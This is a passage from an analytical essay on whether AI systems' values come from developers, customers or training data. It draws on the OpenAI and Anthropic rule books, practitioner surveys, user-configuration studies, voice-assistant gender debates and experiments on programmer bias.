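Developers also use their judgement in the last step before release, because test results can conflict. Test results for the flattering version of GPT-4o did conflict, and OpenAI's staff chose to follow the trial users.

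### Two rule books

OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar chatbots to similar people, so differences between their rule books are a rough test of how much demand determines the rules. OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also dropped most of its style rules and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". Mowshowitz remarks in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that few people would disagree with the five values but that they often conflict. Anthropic published the current form of its constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026.

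The companies disagree about how far to rely on rules. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as centred on character and virtue. OpenAI argues that explicit rules let outsiders tell a fault from an intended behaviour and debate where the limits should be. Anthropic worries that a narrow rule can teach a model the wrong lesson. If Claude always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. The companies may disagree less than they seem to, since OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. But Mowshowitz thinks the October rewrite widened the gap.

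OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about whether a model should have moral aims of its own. OpenAI regards benefiting humanity as the company's goal and doesn't want its models to pursue that goal independently. It says it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society. In October it removed the sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious, and described this as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a style. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own and to refuse even Anthropic if the company asks for something seriously unethical, although Anthropic gives higher priority to Claude not undermining human oversight.

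OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that a user can override with an explicit instruction, such as asking the model to take a different factual stance. Anthropic wants Claude to tell essentially no lies, including polite ones. The practical difference is small, because Anthropic doesn't count role-play or a persuasive essay as lying if the user asked for it, and OpenAI also wants its models to avoid white lies that amount to flattery. A student can practice debating against either company's model.

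Most customers have probably never compared these documents, and few are likely to choose a chatbot because its maker prefers virtue to rules. In the earlier model, t is close to zero on such questions, so the developer decides.

### Cruelty to AI models

In late 2026, Anthropic and Microsoft took opposite positions on protecting the welfare of AI models. On 8 October, Anthropic announced a ban, starting 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. The ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, and research, according to *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (Business Standard, October 2026). Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do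 not suffer. TechSpot reported in December that he called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous" because, he said, models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

Customers' wishes don't easily explain this disagreement. Both companies sell to large businesses and to the public, and Microsoft has offered Anthropic's models inside its own Copilot assistant since 2025. The ban probably costs Anthropic very little, since few paying customers want to abuse a chatbot at length, so its leaders are free to act on their views. Each company may partly be advertising, with Anthropic presenting itself as conscientious and Microsoft as a maker of dependable tools. The disagreement is also partly about facts, since Suleyman and Anthropic's leaders might agree about how to treat a being that certainly suffered. Still, both positions were commercially viable,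 and a few people at each company chose which one to take.

### Whether AI practitioners differ from the public

For the underspecification argument to hold, the people who fill the gaps must also differ from everyone else. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Jakesch and colleagues tested this by surveying three groups in the United States: 743 people who matched the census on characteristics such as age, race and income; 755 crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks, such as labelling data); and 175 people who worked on AI. After removing participants who failed more than one attention check, they had 516, 607 and 140 left, respectively.

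Participants chose the five most important of twelve values for AI systems. They then rated how important particular values were in settings such as a clinic that predicts disease or a streaming service that recommends films, and said which value should take priority when two conflicted.

In the census sample, 76 percent put safety among their five priorities, and over 60 percent chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers answered much like the census sample, except that they chose accountability less often. AI practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. They also gave most values lower ratings in the particular settings. They rated even fairness, which they had chosen more often, slightly lower than the census sample did once the researchers had adjusted for demographics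 and politics.

All three groups put privacy above performance, and safety above both autonomy and transparency. The public split almost evenly between fairness and performance, while practitioners leaned towards fairness. The researchers estimate that politics explains about 27 percent of this difference. About 52 percent of the practitioners called themselves liberal, compared with 26 percent of the census sample. After adjustment for politics and demographics, the practitioners' lean towards fairness over performance was too small to distinguish from zero. Familiarity with machine learning predicted almost nothing, so technical training doesn't appear to be the cause.

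These results support the claim that practitioners differ from the public, but the difference is modest. Statistical models that combined the setting with each participant's group, demographics and experience accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variation in the importance ratings. People within each group disagreed with one another far more than the groups did on average. Most of the practitioners had answered a call on Twitter and may not resemble the staff of a leading AI company. The survey measured what people said about values, so experiments that compare programmers' work are better evidence about what they build.

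*From Values to Frameworks* (Roberts and Zarrin, 2025) examines how practitioners reason when values conflict. It draws on half-hour interviews with 11 people who build, market or sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. Each interview used three invented dilemmas from manufacturing. The first involved an agent that used aggressive but legal tactics, the second an agent that scheduled workers in a way that might disadvantage some groups, and the third an agent that bought supplies with or without regard to their environmental impact.

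Roberts and Zarrin expected participants to weigh the twelve values from the 2022 survey, but most rarely mentioned them. Some reasoned from what was legal and what the customer wanted. One software engineer asked whether it would be OneNote's fault if he used the note-taking program to plan a robbery. Others thought mainly about safeguards, such as having a person make the final decision. A third group appealed directly to morality, including a product manager who said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong". Most participants kept to one way of reasoning.

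Three of the product managers had the same job title but reasoned in three different ways. A product's behavior could therefore depend on which of them a company puts in charge, as the underspecification argument predicts. The managers who defer to customers complicate the argument, however. One said customers are often "just closer to the decision-making process", and that manager's product would reflect its customers' values because of the manager's outlook. Eleven interviews about imaginary products can't show how common each way of reasoning is.

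### Who writes the code now

Crawford's "creators" were largely people who wrote software and chose its data. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind said in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. So programmers still influence the code, though they spend more of their time giving instructions and checking results.

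The training code never contained most of a language model's values, so the change matters less for those values than it might seem. The same program can train a blunt model or a flattering one, depending on the example answers and the rewards. As programmers write less of the code, more of the developer's influence comes from the people who write the rules, set the rewards and design the tests that a model must pass. There are probably fewer of them than there are programmers. OpenAI says that dozens of people have written parts of the Model Spec and that many more have commented on it.

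An AI system that writes code also fills gaps in its instructions. If a researcher asks a coding agent to remove low-quality text from the training data, the agent has to decide what counts as low quality, and its earlier training shapes that decision. In this way, the values of the people who wrote last year's rules can influence next year's model, even if those people have left the company. Having one system make so many choices is also risky. The different habits of a hundred programmers will partly cancel out, but a hundred copies of one model may all lean the same way, which would move the result in the earlier example by far more than 0.1. Human reviewers can catch some of this if they notice choices that each look harmless.

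### The objection that a rule book is a forecast of demand

People who think AI reflects its consumers' values can accept nearly all of this but interpret it differently. Companies pay their staff to serve customers, so a rule that an employee writes may be a guess about what customers will want. On this reading, the Model Spec is a forecast of what users, regulators and journalists will accept. OpenAI's own account gives this view some support. The company's stated goals for the Model Spec include empowering users and business customers and maintaining its "license to operate". Staff from its product, legal and communications teams help to shape the text, and the company says that it has revised the document as it has learned more about users' preferences.

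The objection works well for some rules. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced clearer principles on how its models should handle relational interactions with teenagers. OpenAI's staff may have cared about teenagers' welfare, but parents and regulators would have pushed the company in the same direction anyway. It is harder to classify a commitment not to train models for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit users. That commitment could come from the staff's principles or from an expectation that people will stay longer with a company they trust.

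However, if every rule that reduces sales today counts as an investment in future sales, no rule could ever be evidence that AI follows its developers. A company's decisions after it learns what people want are more informative. In 2025 OpenAI asked members of the public what they thought of its rules, then accepted some of their suggestions and rejected others. One rejected suggestion was to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI feared would lead to mass targeting of individuals. The company knew what the participants wanted and decided against it, though they were survey respondents and not necessarily customers.

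A forecast also depends on who makes it. OpenAI's staff have to predict the wishes of hundreds of millions of people, many of whom don't yet know what they want from a chatbot. OpenAI says it was pleasantly surprised that its staff can often reach real consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely. That may show that the rules are good, but a group of similar people would also reach consensus quickly. Jakesch and colleagues point to a known risk in such groups, whose members tend to assume that the wider population shares their opinion.

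### Changing a system's values through its developers

If developers' judgement determines an AI system's values, informing customers will achieve little on the many points they never notice. Remedies would have to change who makes the choices, or what those people must disclose and whom they must consult.

The oldest proposal is to hire a more varied group of developers. The New Republic article suggests that programs might not reflect "a white, male worldview" if more developers were black or women. Ingram likewise argues in *Constructing AI* that systems reflect their creators' values as well as their data and mathematical models, and that building beneficial AI requires changing how people construct it. In the 2022 survey, women made up 40 percent of the practitioners and 52 percent of the census sample, while black participants made up 2.2 percent and 15 percent, respectively. Jakesch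 and colleagues estimate that these differences explain about 15 percent of the gap between the practitioners' ratings of ethical values and the census sample's higher ratings. If the correlation reflects a real effect, a workforce that matched the census on sex and race might close about that much of the gap.

Hiring people with different politics might do more for fairness, though companies seldom mean political diversity when they talk about diversity. Participants who reported experience of discrimination did not favour fairness over performance more than others did, so a recruiter can't infer people's values from their backgrounds. If rules and rewards now matter more than code, variety among the people who write those rules and rewards matters more than variety among programmers.

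Publishing the rules lets outsiders argue with choices they would otherwise have to guess at. Mowshowitz could criticise the removal of "love humanity" because OpenAI publishes each version of its Model Spec, so he could compare the new text with the old. A model may still not follow the published rules, and OpenAI admits that training can lag behind the document or teach behaviour that contradicts it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how closely its models comply, and the company reports broad improvement over successive models. The published rules also omit the weights on reward signals and the full training methods, so readers can learn what a company intends but not how it resolves every conflict in practice.

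Public input goes further because it lets people outside the company influence the rules themselves. Early in 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had led to some changes. That August, *Collective alignment* (2025) described a larger effort in which over 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to contentious questions. OpenAI found that their rankings mostly agreed with the Model Spec and revised some passages where they didn't.

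A thousand people can't represent everyone who uses ChatGPT, let alone everyone it affects, and averaging their views would hide the disagreements between countries that Carroll and colleagues found. OpenAI also kept the power to choose the questions and to reject the answers, as it did with tailored political content. People who distrust the company will think this defeats the purpose of consulting the public, while those who worry about majorities voting for harmful rules may welcome it, although they are then relying on the judgement of OpenAI's staff.

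## How designers' picture of the user enters the product

Even designers who want only to please their users can't ask all of them what they want, so they work from a picture of what users are like (the imagined user). On a third view of where a system's values come from, both consumers and developers influence the system through this picture. Users' expectations reach a product only as designers understand them, and designers fill gaps in what they know by drawing on their own lives, their employer's plans and earlier products.

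Thomas Edison's film business is an early example. Carlson, in *Artifacts and Frames of Meaning* (1992), describes how Edison's managers made wholesome comedies, Bible stories and patriotic dramas around 1910, when cinema audiences were largely working class and rival companies offered them romance and, soon, famous actors. Carlson doubts that the managers were trying to improve anyone. They wanted to make money, but they didn't understand the audience, so they assumed it consisted of people like themselves and mostly followed their own taste. The films eventually sold poorly, and Edison closed the studio in 1918, though an antitrust case and his company's reluctance to pay for longer films also contributed.

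A developer that has no wish to impose its views can make the same error. In the earlier profit formula, a developer with L = 0 that knows its users' average position, 0.38, ships 0.38. If it guesses that this average is halfway between 0.38 and its own position of 0.9, it ships 0.64.

### Configuring the user

The sociologist Steve Woolgar spent eighteen months as a project manager's assistant at a company that made microcomputers for schools. *Configuring the User*, a 1990 paper that appeared in *A Sociology of Monsters* (Law, 1991), describes what he saw. Woolgar used "configuring" to mean that a company decides who its users are and sets limits on what they are likely to do.

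Nobody at the company had a complete picture of the user. A technical writer asked the marketing department who the target customers were and found it had no list. The support staff, who answered customers' calls, thought the engineers had no idea what users were like. They passed around stories, including one about a school that left its computer in the box for up to four months because the staff were too scared to unpack it. People in engineering argued that users knew only what was already on sale, so the managing director's vision was a better guide to what users would want. The new computer had to suit primary schools, universities, businesses and government offices at once. One employee said the trick was to find the best fit among them, but doubted that anyone knew what "best fit" meant.

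Before the launch, the company tested the computer and its manuals on a few people, but secrecy ruled out most real customers. When Woolgar offered to play the novice, a colleague told him sharply that nobody inside the company could see things as a user does. He became one of the six test subjects anyway. The others were two night-shift workers from the factory, a technical writer, a psychologist working there temporarily, and the head of the department that ran the tests.

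The testers kept steering these stand-ins towards what they thought a real user would do. One said, "Of course you would know how to use WRITE", a program on the machine. The trials revealed some faults, such as a confusing diagram in the manual, but they tested the computer against the staff's idea of a user and could not show whether that idea was right.

Woolgar's paper concentrates on the months before launch, when designers have the most control. *Reconfiguring the user* draws on fieldwork with developers who involve users throughout a project, and argues that users and employers also configure the designers. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams want researchers to link a series of studies over time, because studying one project at a single point can't show how each side influences the other.

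### Designers who design for themselves

In *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992), the French sociologist Madeleine Akrich argues that designers imagine people with particular tastes, skills, motives and political prejudices, and then build a product for a world that contains them. She calls the result a "script" because, like a film script, the design specifies who is supposed to act and how. Real people may refuse the part or play it differently, so Akrich compares the user designers imagined with the people who actually receive the product.

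She did this in Africa with a solar lighting kit that a French government agency had promoted. The kit consisted of a panel, a battery and a lamp. Its wires came in fixed lengths that didn't suit every room, its plugs were non-standard, and shops outside the capital didn't stock the right batteries or tubes. The only switch was on the lamp itself, usually out of reach. Each of these choices made sense if the user might break the kit. Short wires wasted less power, while non-standard plugs and sealed batteries discouraged tampering. The designers worried about tampering because their clients, who were the donor agency and the recipient governments rather than the households using the kit, wanted it to work under all circumstances.

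Akrich later observed that designers often take themselves as the typical user, a habit researchers call the "I-methodology". Rommes, van Oost and Oudshoorn, in *Gender in the Design of the Digital City of Amsterdam*, found this habit among people trying hard to avoid it. The Digital City was an online community that opened in January 1994 to bring the internet to everyone. Its founders put terminals in public places, translated most of the software into Dutch and set up a telephone help desk. By April, only 9 percent of its users were women, according to a survey.

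Rommes and colleagues interviewed the founders and traced several design choices to the founders' tastes. The founders wanted every feature of the internet, so they added about six software packages to a simple menu program. The same key then did different things in different places. Their main programmer had enjoyed discovering the internet by trial and error and wanted newcomers to learn that way too. According to the manual, the basics were easy for anyone who had worked with a computer before. In the Netherlands in 1994, more men than women had done so.

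The survey can't show how many women the design put off, since men also owned most of the computers. The interviews are better evidence of how the founders pictured their users. None of them meant to exclude women, and a woman, Marleen Stikker, led the project. She and her colleagues were fascinated by the new technology, unlike most people in Amsterdam. This is a problem for the proposal to change a system's values by hiring a more varied team, because people who differ in sex or race may still share the enthusiasm that brought them to the job.

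### One expectation, from interview to revision

Most companies now use more formal methods than Woolgar's microcomputer maker did, but a user's wish can still change at every stage of design. Suppose a company is designing a smart speaker, and a 74-year-old woman tells its interviewer, "I'd like it to remind me about my tablets, but not when I have visitors."

The interviewer writes down "wants medication reminders, values privacy" and leaves out the visitors. In a later market survey of 2,000 people, 70 percent say reminders would be useful. The survey measures how common the wish is, but it can't detect a condition that the question left out.

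Next, the designers turn their notes into a persona, an invented typical user with a name and a short biography, in this case "Margaret, 74, who lives alone and is becoming forgetful". The woman they interviewed never said she was forgetful. She wanted a convenience, and the designers added the forgetfulness because it seemed to explain why someone her age would ask for it. A persona can keep a team from designing for itself, but it can also make a stereotype look like a research finding.

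A designer may also ask a language model to draft Margaret's biography, which gives the model's developer some influence over the speaker. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026), Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues gave 18 designers twenty minutes to invent an AI product around a value of their choice, with help from a generative AI tool. The designers recognised that the tool's assumptions could pass into their products. They were better at spotting possible harms than at saying how a product would fulfil the value they had chosen.

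The team then writes a requirement that the speaker announce each reminder aloud within 60 seconds of the set time. Nobody asked for spoken reminders, but they are the obvious choice for a speaker. The requirement leaves out discretion because engineers can test whether a reminder is on time but not whether it is tactful.

For most households, the default setting matters more than the requirement. The speaker also has a silent reminder, a flashing light, which owners can turn on in a menu. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 households would prefer the light when they have company, but only 50 find the menu. The usage records would then show 950 households with spoken reminders, and a manager could easily conclude that 95 percent of customers like them.

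In the user test, each participant sits with a tester and sets a reminder. Everybody succeeds, and the original problem can't arise because nobody has visitors. When a test does reveal a problem, designers may at first blame the participant. *Unwrapping the Computer* describes a session in IBM's British usability lab in the early 1990s, when designers behind a two-way mirror laughed and joked as a test user struggled to unpack a new computer.

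After the launch, some owners turn the reminders off. The company can see this from its records but not why they did it, so the team guesses that the voice is too loud and lowers the volume. The company may learn the reason only when a customer complains that the speaker discussed her tablets in front of her guests. The designers then have to fix a problem that the first interviewee had told them about at the start. Users' ratings also give developers feedback, and with language models those ratings can be used to change the system itself.

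### When the picture is good enough

Designers can sometimes get users right even when they can't meet them. *User Representations as a Design Resource* (Savolainen and Hyysalo, 2021) follows an industrial manufacturer developing a battery-powered version of its machines, based on 37 interviews and observation of 33 project meetings between 2014 and 2018. To keep the project secret, management banned all research with outside users. The designers consulted colleagues who had once worked in their customers' trade, studied earlier products and rivals' machines, and borrowed ideas from luggage such as trumpet cases. The machine received excellent reviews in its final tests.

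Savolainen and Hyysalo think that the early research was too quick to treat designers as misguided. An earlier review found more than 30 kinds of source for designers' picture of the user, including regulations, business plans and professional experience, so a designer's private taste is only one of many. Direct contact with users also has dangers. They cite a study of an online game whose developers designed for an "average user" in order to resist several loud groups of players lobbying for their own interests.

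But the manufacturer had a long history with a specific trade. A company launching a new kind of chatbot for the general public has no retired users in-house to consult, so its position is closer to Edison's than to the manufacturer's.

Users can also correct designers' picture of them by what they do after the launch. In *How Users Matter* (2003), Oudshoorn and Pinch collect cases of people who modified, resisted or refused to use technologies, and argue that refusal can lead to a better product. In one case, American farm families listened in on their neighbours' calls over shared telephone lines. Telephone companies regarded this as misuse, but manufacturers eventually adapted their equipment to the habit. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, praised the book's argument in an American Scientist review (2004) but complained that the book gave much more space to gender than to age, disability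 or literacy.

Users' resistance has the same limit as pressure from buyers, since people can't object to what they don't notice.

### Why voice assistants sounded female

The best-known AI assistants of the 2010s had female voices, at least in the United States. Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias* reports that Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant traditionally sounded female and together had about 92 percent of the American market for smartphone assistants. Companies and their critics gave opposite explanations for the female voices.

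Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project, notes that companies usually justify a female voice by saying that users prefer one, especially from something that offers support. Amazon said it had tried many voices on customers and in an internal trial, and had kept the one that tested best. Outsiders can't judge this claim without the results, including how large the margin was and how many of the listeners worked for Amazon.

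UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, blamed sexism in voice assistants on their developers. Its 2019 report, *I'd Blush If I Could*, is named after Siri's standard answer to a sexual insult. According to UN News' *Are robots sexist?*, the agency's explanation was that hardly any women worked in the technical teams. UNESCO also thought that people learned from the assistants what to expect of women. In a passage that TechCentral quoted, it accused Apple and Amazon of making assistants that met abuse with "catch-me-if-you-can flirtation".

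Experiments partly support the companies. In *Does social desirability bias favor humans?* (2011), Mitchell and colleagues played recorded voices to men and women, and both groups described the female voices as warmer. A test of unconscious preference found that women favoured female voices but men favoured neither. An older experiment suggests that the preference depends on the job. In *Are Machines Gender Neutral?* (1997), Nass, Moon and Green reported that people rated a computer with a female voice as more informative about love and relationships, and one with a male voice as more informative about computers. So a company that tests voices for a "helpful assistant" may be measuring a stereotype about who ought to help. Apple launched Siri with a female voice in America and a male one in Britain, which is hard to reconcile with a universal preference.

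UNESCO's evidence about developers is weaker than its evidence about the products. TechRadar's *Alexa, Siri, and Google Assistant promote sexist attitudes towards women, says UN* reports that the agency cited women's share of information technology patents in G20 countries, which is only 7 percent. But mostly male teams have built nearly every kind of software, including software with male voices, and no mostly female team had built a comparable assistant. *The Digital City* also suggests that changing who is on the design team may not change the team's picture of the user.

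Each explanation is more persuasive for a different part of the product. Customers' preferences could account for the voice, since the companies had reason to test it and buyers would hear it at once. They explain the replies to insults less well. It is unlikely that many customers chose Siri for its coy response to abuse, so the people who wrote that response probably relied on their own sense of what was funny and harmless. Apple later replaced it with "I don't know how to respond to that", according to ISPR's *Virtual assistants reinforce gender bias, UN finds*.

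The companies changed the voices too. By 2019 Google was assigning new American users one of two voices at random, labelled by colour instead of sex. In 2021 Apple stopped choosing a default voice for English speakers and asked them to pick one during setup, and Amazon added a male-sounding voice to Alexa but kept the original as the default. Customers' tastes had not obviously shifted before these changes, so public criticism and the companies' own views on diversity, which Apple cited, are more likely causes.

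### Practitioners at three smart-home companies

For *From Rights to Rites*, Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026) asked people who build such products how they decide what users expect. Between February and April 2025 they interviewed 33 practitioners at Amazon Alexa, Google Nest and Microsoft Azure IoT: 19 designers and user researchers, 10 developers and engineers, and 4 product managers and others in research roles. The interviews lasted 65 minutes on average, and most took place at company offices in India and Britain. Participants described particular episodes, such as a launch or a complaint. The first author labelled the transcripts line by line, and the team grouped the labels into a general account of the practitioners' work.

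According to this account, practitioners draw on three sources when they set expectations for a new product. The first is cultural ideas about care, politeness, privacy and authority in the home. The second is the company's policies, legal duties and brand, which limit what the product may do. The third is the practitioners' own professional and personal values.

Law, culture and designers' own judgment can all shape a single feature. Company policy required one product to announce that it was recording but didn't fix the wording, and the staff softened the announcement so that it wouldn't interrupt conversation. "We follow GDPR but soften the tone; ethics should still feel polite", said one participant, referring to the European Union's data protection law. The legal rule came from outside the company, the idea of politeness came from the culture the staff had in mind, and the staff themselves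 chose to put politeness ahead of prominence. That choice may also have suited the company, since people are less likely to object to a recording notice they barely register.

After release, the practitioners watched for signs that they had misjudged a household. They treated hesitation, disengagement and long silences as possible evidence of discomfort, and adjusted a feature's timing or how much it did without asking. Unprompted help can seem attentive in one home and intrusive in another, so they tried to make automatic actions easy to refuse or reverse. When a product had offended people, they distinguished fixing the fault from acknowledging that the company had overstepped.

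A family that stops talking to its smart speaker may be offended, bored or on holiday. The practitioner can't tell which from the silence alone and has to supply the explanation, much as the designers of the tablet reminder did.

The interviews show that consumers' influence is hard to separate from developers' in daily work, but not how much influence each has. Vishwarupe and colleagues recruited through professional networks and interviewed no households, so the study records what practitioners believe users expect. People who agree to discuss the ethics of their work are also likely to be more conscientious than most, and to describe themselves that way.

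### Whether companies create the wants they serve

When practitioners set users' expectations, it is harder to claim that companies merely follow those expectations. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made the general version of this argument in *The Affluent Society* (1958). He wrote that production in a rich society creates many of the wants it satisfies, actively through advertising and passively because people want what their neighbours have. He called this the dependence effect. If people want something only because companies make and promote it, Galbraith argued, satisfying that want is poor evidence that the product was worth making.

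Default settings can have the same effect without any advertising. Suppose that 55 of 100 people prefer a female voice and 45 a male one, and that a fifth of those given the voice they didn't prefer come to prefer it after using it. If a company launches with a female voice, its next survey will show that 64 people prefer it, the original 55 plus 9 converts. If it launches with a male voice, the survey will show 56 who prefer that, including 11 converts. In both cases the survey would seem to confirm that the company had understood its customers.

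In a case from Oudshoorn and Pinch's book, a company designed its "Ladyshave" for women it assumed were afraid of technology. Because the shaver hid its workings, the women who used it had few chances to learn about them, and so may have come to fit the assumption a little better.

Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, and thought only a few, such as those for food, shelter and sex, are inborn. But he argued that people learn to want novels and symphonies too, and that acquiring a taste for literature from books doesn't make it unimportant or any less their own. Hayek also distinguished influencing wants from determining them. Each producer tries to sway consumers, but rival producers, friends, schools and customs influence them as well, and consumers still choose among the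 offers.

Hayek's first point seems right, and it counts against treating a preference for a warm or female-sounding assistant as false merely because products encouraged it. His second point depends on companies offering different products. When nearly all leading assistants sounded female, an American who wanted a male voice by default had little to choose from, and competition did nothing to change the habit. Galbraith's argument is therefore most useful here as a warning that a preference people formed while using a product can be their own and still be weak evidence of what they would have wanted from a different one.

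### Changing a system's values through the imagined user

If values enter through designers' picture of the user, new customers or new staff will do little to change the product's values unless that picture changes too. A company can keep interviewees' exact words beside each requirement, so that an engineer who reads "announce aloud" also reads "not when I have visitors". It can also test products in real homes with people unconnected to the company, and interview people who tried the product and gave it up, since they are missing from usage records.

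Defaults influence the evidence that designers later rely on. MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes says UN study* reports that UNESCO wanted companies to stop making assistants female by default and to explore voices that sound "genderless". Apple's solution is to ask each user to choose a voice, which removes the default but still limits people to the voices on the list.

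Google's random assignment also works as an experiment. If people who receive a male voice keep it as often as others keep a female one, habit probably explains much of the supposed preference. If they switch much more often, the companies' original claim about their customers was closer to the truth. The same method could test how blunt a chatbot should be, or how readily it should offer unsolicited advice, provided users can find the setting and know they may change it.

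## Programmers or training data as the source of a system's values

Random assignment can test claims about programmers as well as customers. If programmers' own traits shape their software, people with different traits should write measurably different programs from the same data. If the data determines the result, changing the data should matter more than changing the programmer. Researchers at Columbia University made this comparison in 2019.

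### Four hundred engineers and a maths test

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to each write a program that predicts how well a person does in mathematics from the biographical facts on a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. The programs made 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 new people, and the researchers could check every prediction against real test scores from an international survey of adult skills.

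The researchers assigned the engineers at random to one of four conditions:

- biased training data (the control group)
- representative training data
- biased data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased
- biased data, the reminder, and a plain-language paper on how to correct for a skewed sample

In their preregistered plan, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the biased data as a "dataset of convenience" that fits stereotypes about who is good at maths. If women with high scores are mostly missing from such a sample, a program trained on it will treat being a woman as a sign of a low score, although no engineer wrote that rule.

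The researchers also audited the programs for bias by giving them pairs of candidates who differed only in gender. If a program predicts 260 points for a man and 252 for an otherwise identical woman, the 8-point difference is due to gender alone.

Most of the bias came from the data, but a third of the benefit of better data came through the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to incentives when their data was good. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

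Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female engineers, minority engineers, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. Women made up 29 percent of the engineers, but only about 5 percent, or roughly 20 people, were black or Latino, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between black or Latino engineers and the rest.

Engineers of the same gender did, however, tend to make mistakes about the same candidates, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave more accurate results than averaging two men's. In the invented example below, each number is the gap between a predicted score and the true one.

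| Candidate | First man | Second man | Woman | Average of the two men | Average of first man and woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| 2 | −10 | −10 | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| 3 | +10 | +10 | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| 4 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Typical size of error | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

All three programmers are equally accurate. The mixed pair halves the error because its members go wrong in opposite directions on two of the candidates. Real errors cancel less completely, so the gain would be smaller in practice. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. If skewed data leads all three to score women 8 points too low, any average of their scores for women will also be 8 points too low.

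This result changes the case for a diverse workforce. A company has no reason to expect fairer code from a woman than from a man, but it may gain accuracy by combining their work. Few companies build a product by averaging rival programs, though, and a team that settles on one program early could lose this benefit.

The experiment was a demanding test of the idea that programmers' traits matter, because the engineers had good reason to suppress any bias. They earned better grades or larger bonuses by getting closer to the task's right answer. The underspecification argument, by contrast, is about choices that have no right answer.

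### A puzzle with no right answer

In *Studying the Transfer of Biases from Programmers to Programs* (2020), later published in *AI & Society*, Johansen, Pedersen and Johansen showed people a vertical line with the letters A, E and F on the left and B, C, D and G on the right. Participants imagined that they were programming a children's game in which the player drags H to one side and wins a reward for the correct placement. The instructions left out which side was correct, so participants had to decide.

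People usually justify their choice in one of three ways. Some put H on the left so that each side has four letters. Others put it on the left because, like A, E and F, it consists of straight lines. A third group sees a sequence (one letter on the left, three on the right, two on the left) and puts H on the right to continue it.

About 300 people took part, in three groups: psychology students, computer science students, and people who studied or worked in the arts. Before the task, each participant read a short story about the philosopher who had supposedly invented the puzzle. The philosopher's life was full of "harmony and balance" in one version, "aesthetics and beauty" in another, and order and continuity in a third. A fourth version, for comparison, contained no such hints.

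Participants' backgrounds seemed to influence their choices. Psychology students were more likely to give balance as their reason, and computer science students were more likely to give the sequence. If the groups were alike, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. People from the arts mentioned shape more often than the others, though the sequence was still their most common reason.

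The stories had less effect. Explanations based on balance rose from 28 percent among people who read the neutral story to 43 percent among those who read about harmony. Explanations based on shape rose from 9 to 16 percent with the story about beauty. Neither increase was statistically significant. The story about order had no clear effect, perhaps because participants found its wording unfamiliar.

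Even the difference between the computer science and psychology students is uncertain, because it rests on 71 usable answers and Johansen and colleagues surveyed the two groups differently. The computer science students answered in a lecture hall during a logic course and could choose from a list of ready-made explanations. The psychology students answered wherever they liked and had no list, and the researchers discarded about 40 percent of their explanations as uninterpretable. Some of the gap could come from the list or the logic course.

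This study supports the idea that people fill gaps in their instructions from their own background. However, nobody in it wrote any code, and the bias was deliberately harmless, because putting H on the left hurts no one. The study therefore can't show that a prejudice about race or gender would survive real programming, review and testing.

Neither experiment involved a language model. Cowgill's engineers each wrote a small program from a table of data that someone else had chosen, while the staff of an AI company also collect the text, write the rules and set the rewards. Both experiments compared participants with one another, so neither could detect an assumption that nearly all programmers share. Neither included managers or owners, who may have more influence over a chatbot than any single engineer.

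### Political attitudes in the training text

If data matters more than programmers even for a small prediction program, it could matter far more for a language model, which learns from the writing of millions of people. Most of them wrote as neither the company's staff nor its customers. On this third view, a model takes on attitudes from its training text and from the people hired to rate its answers, and neither consumers nor developers choose those attitudes.

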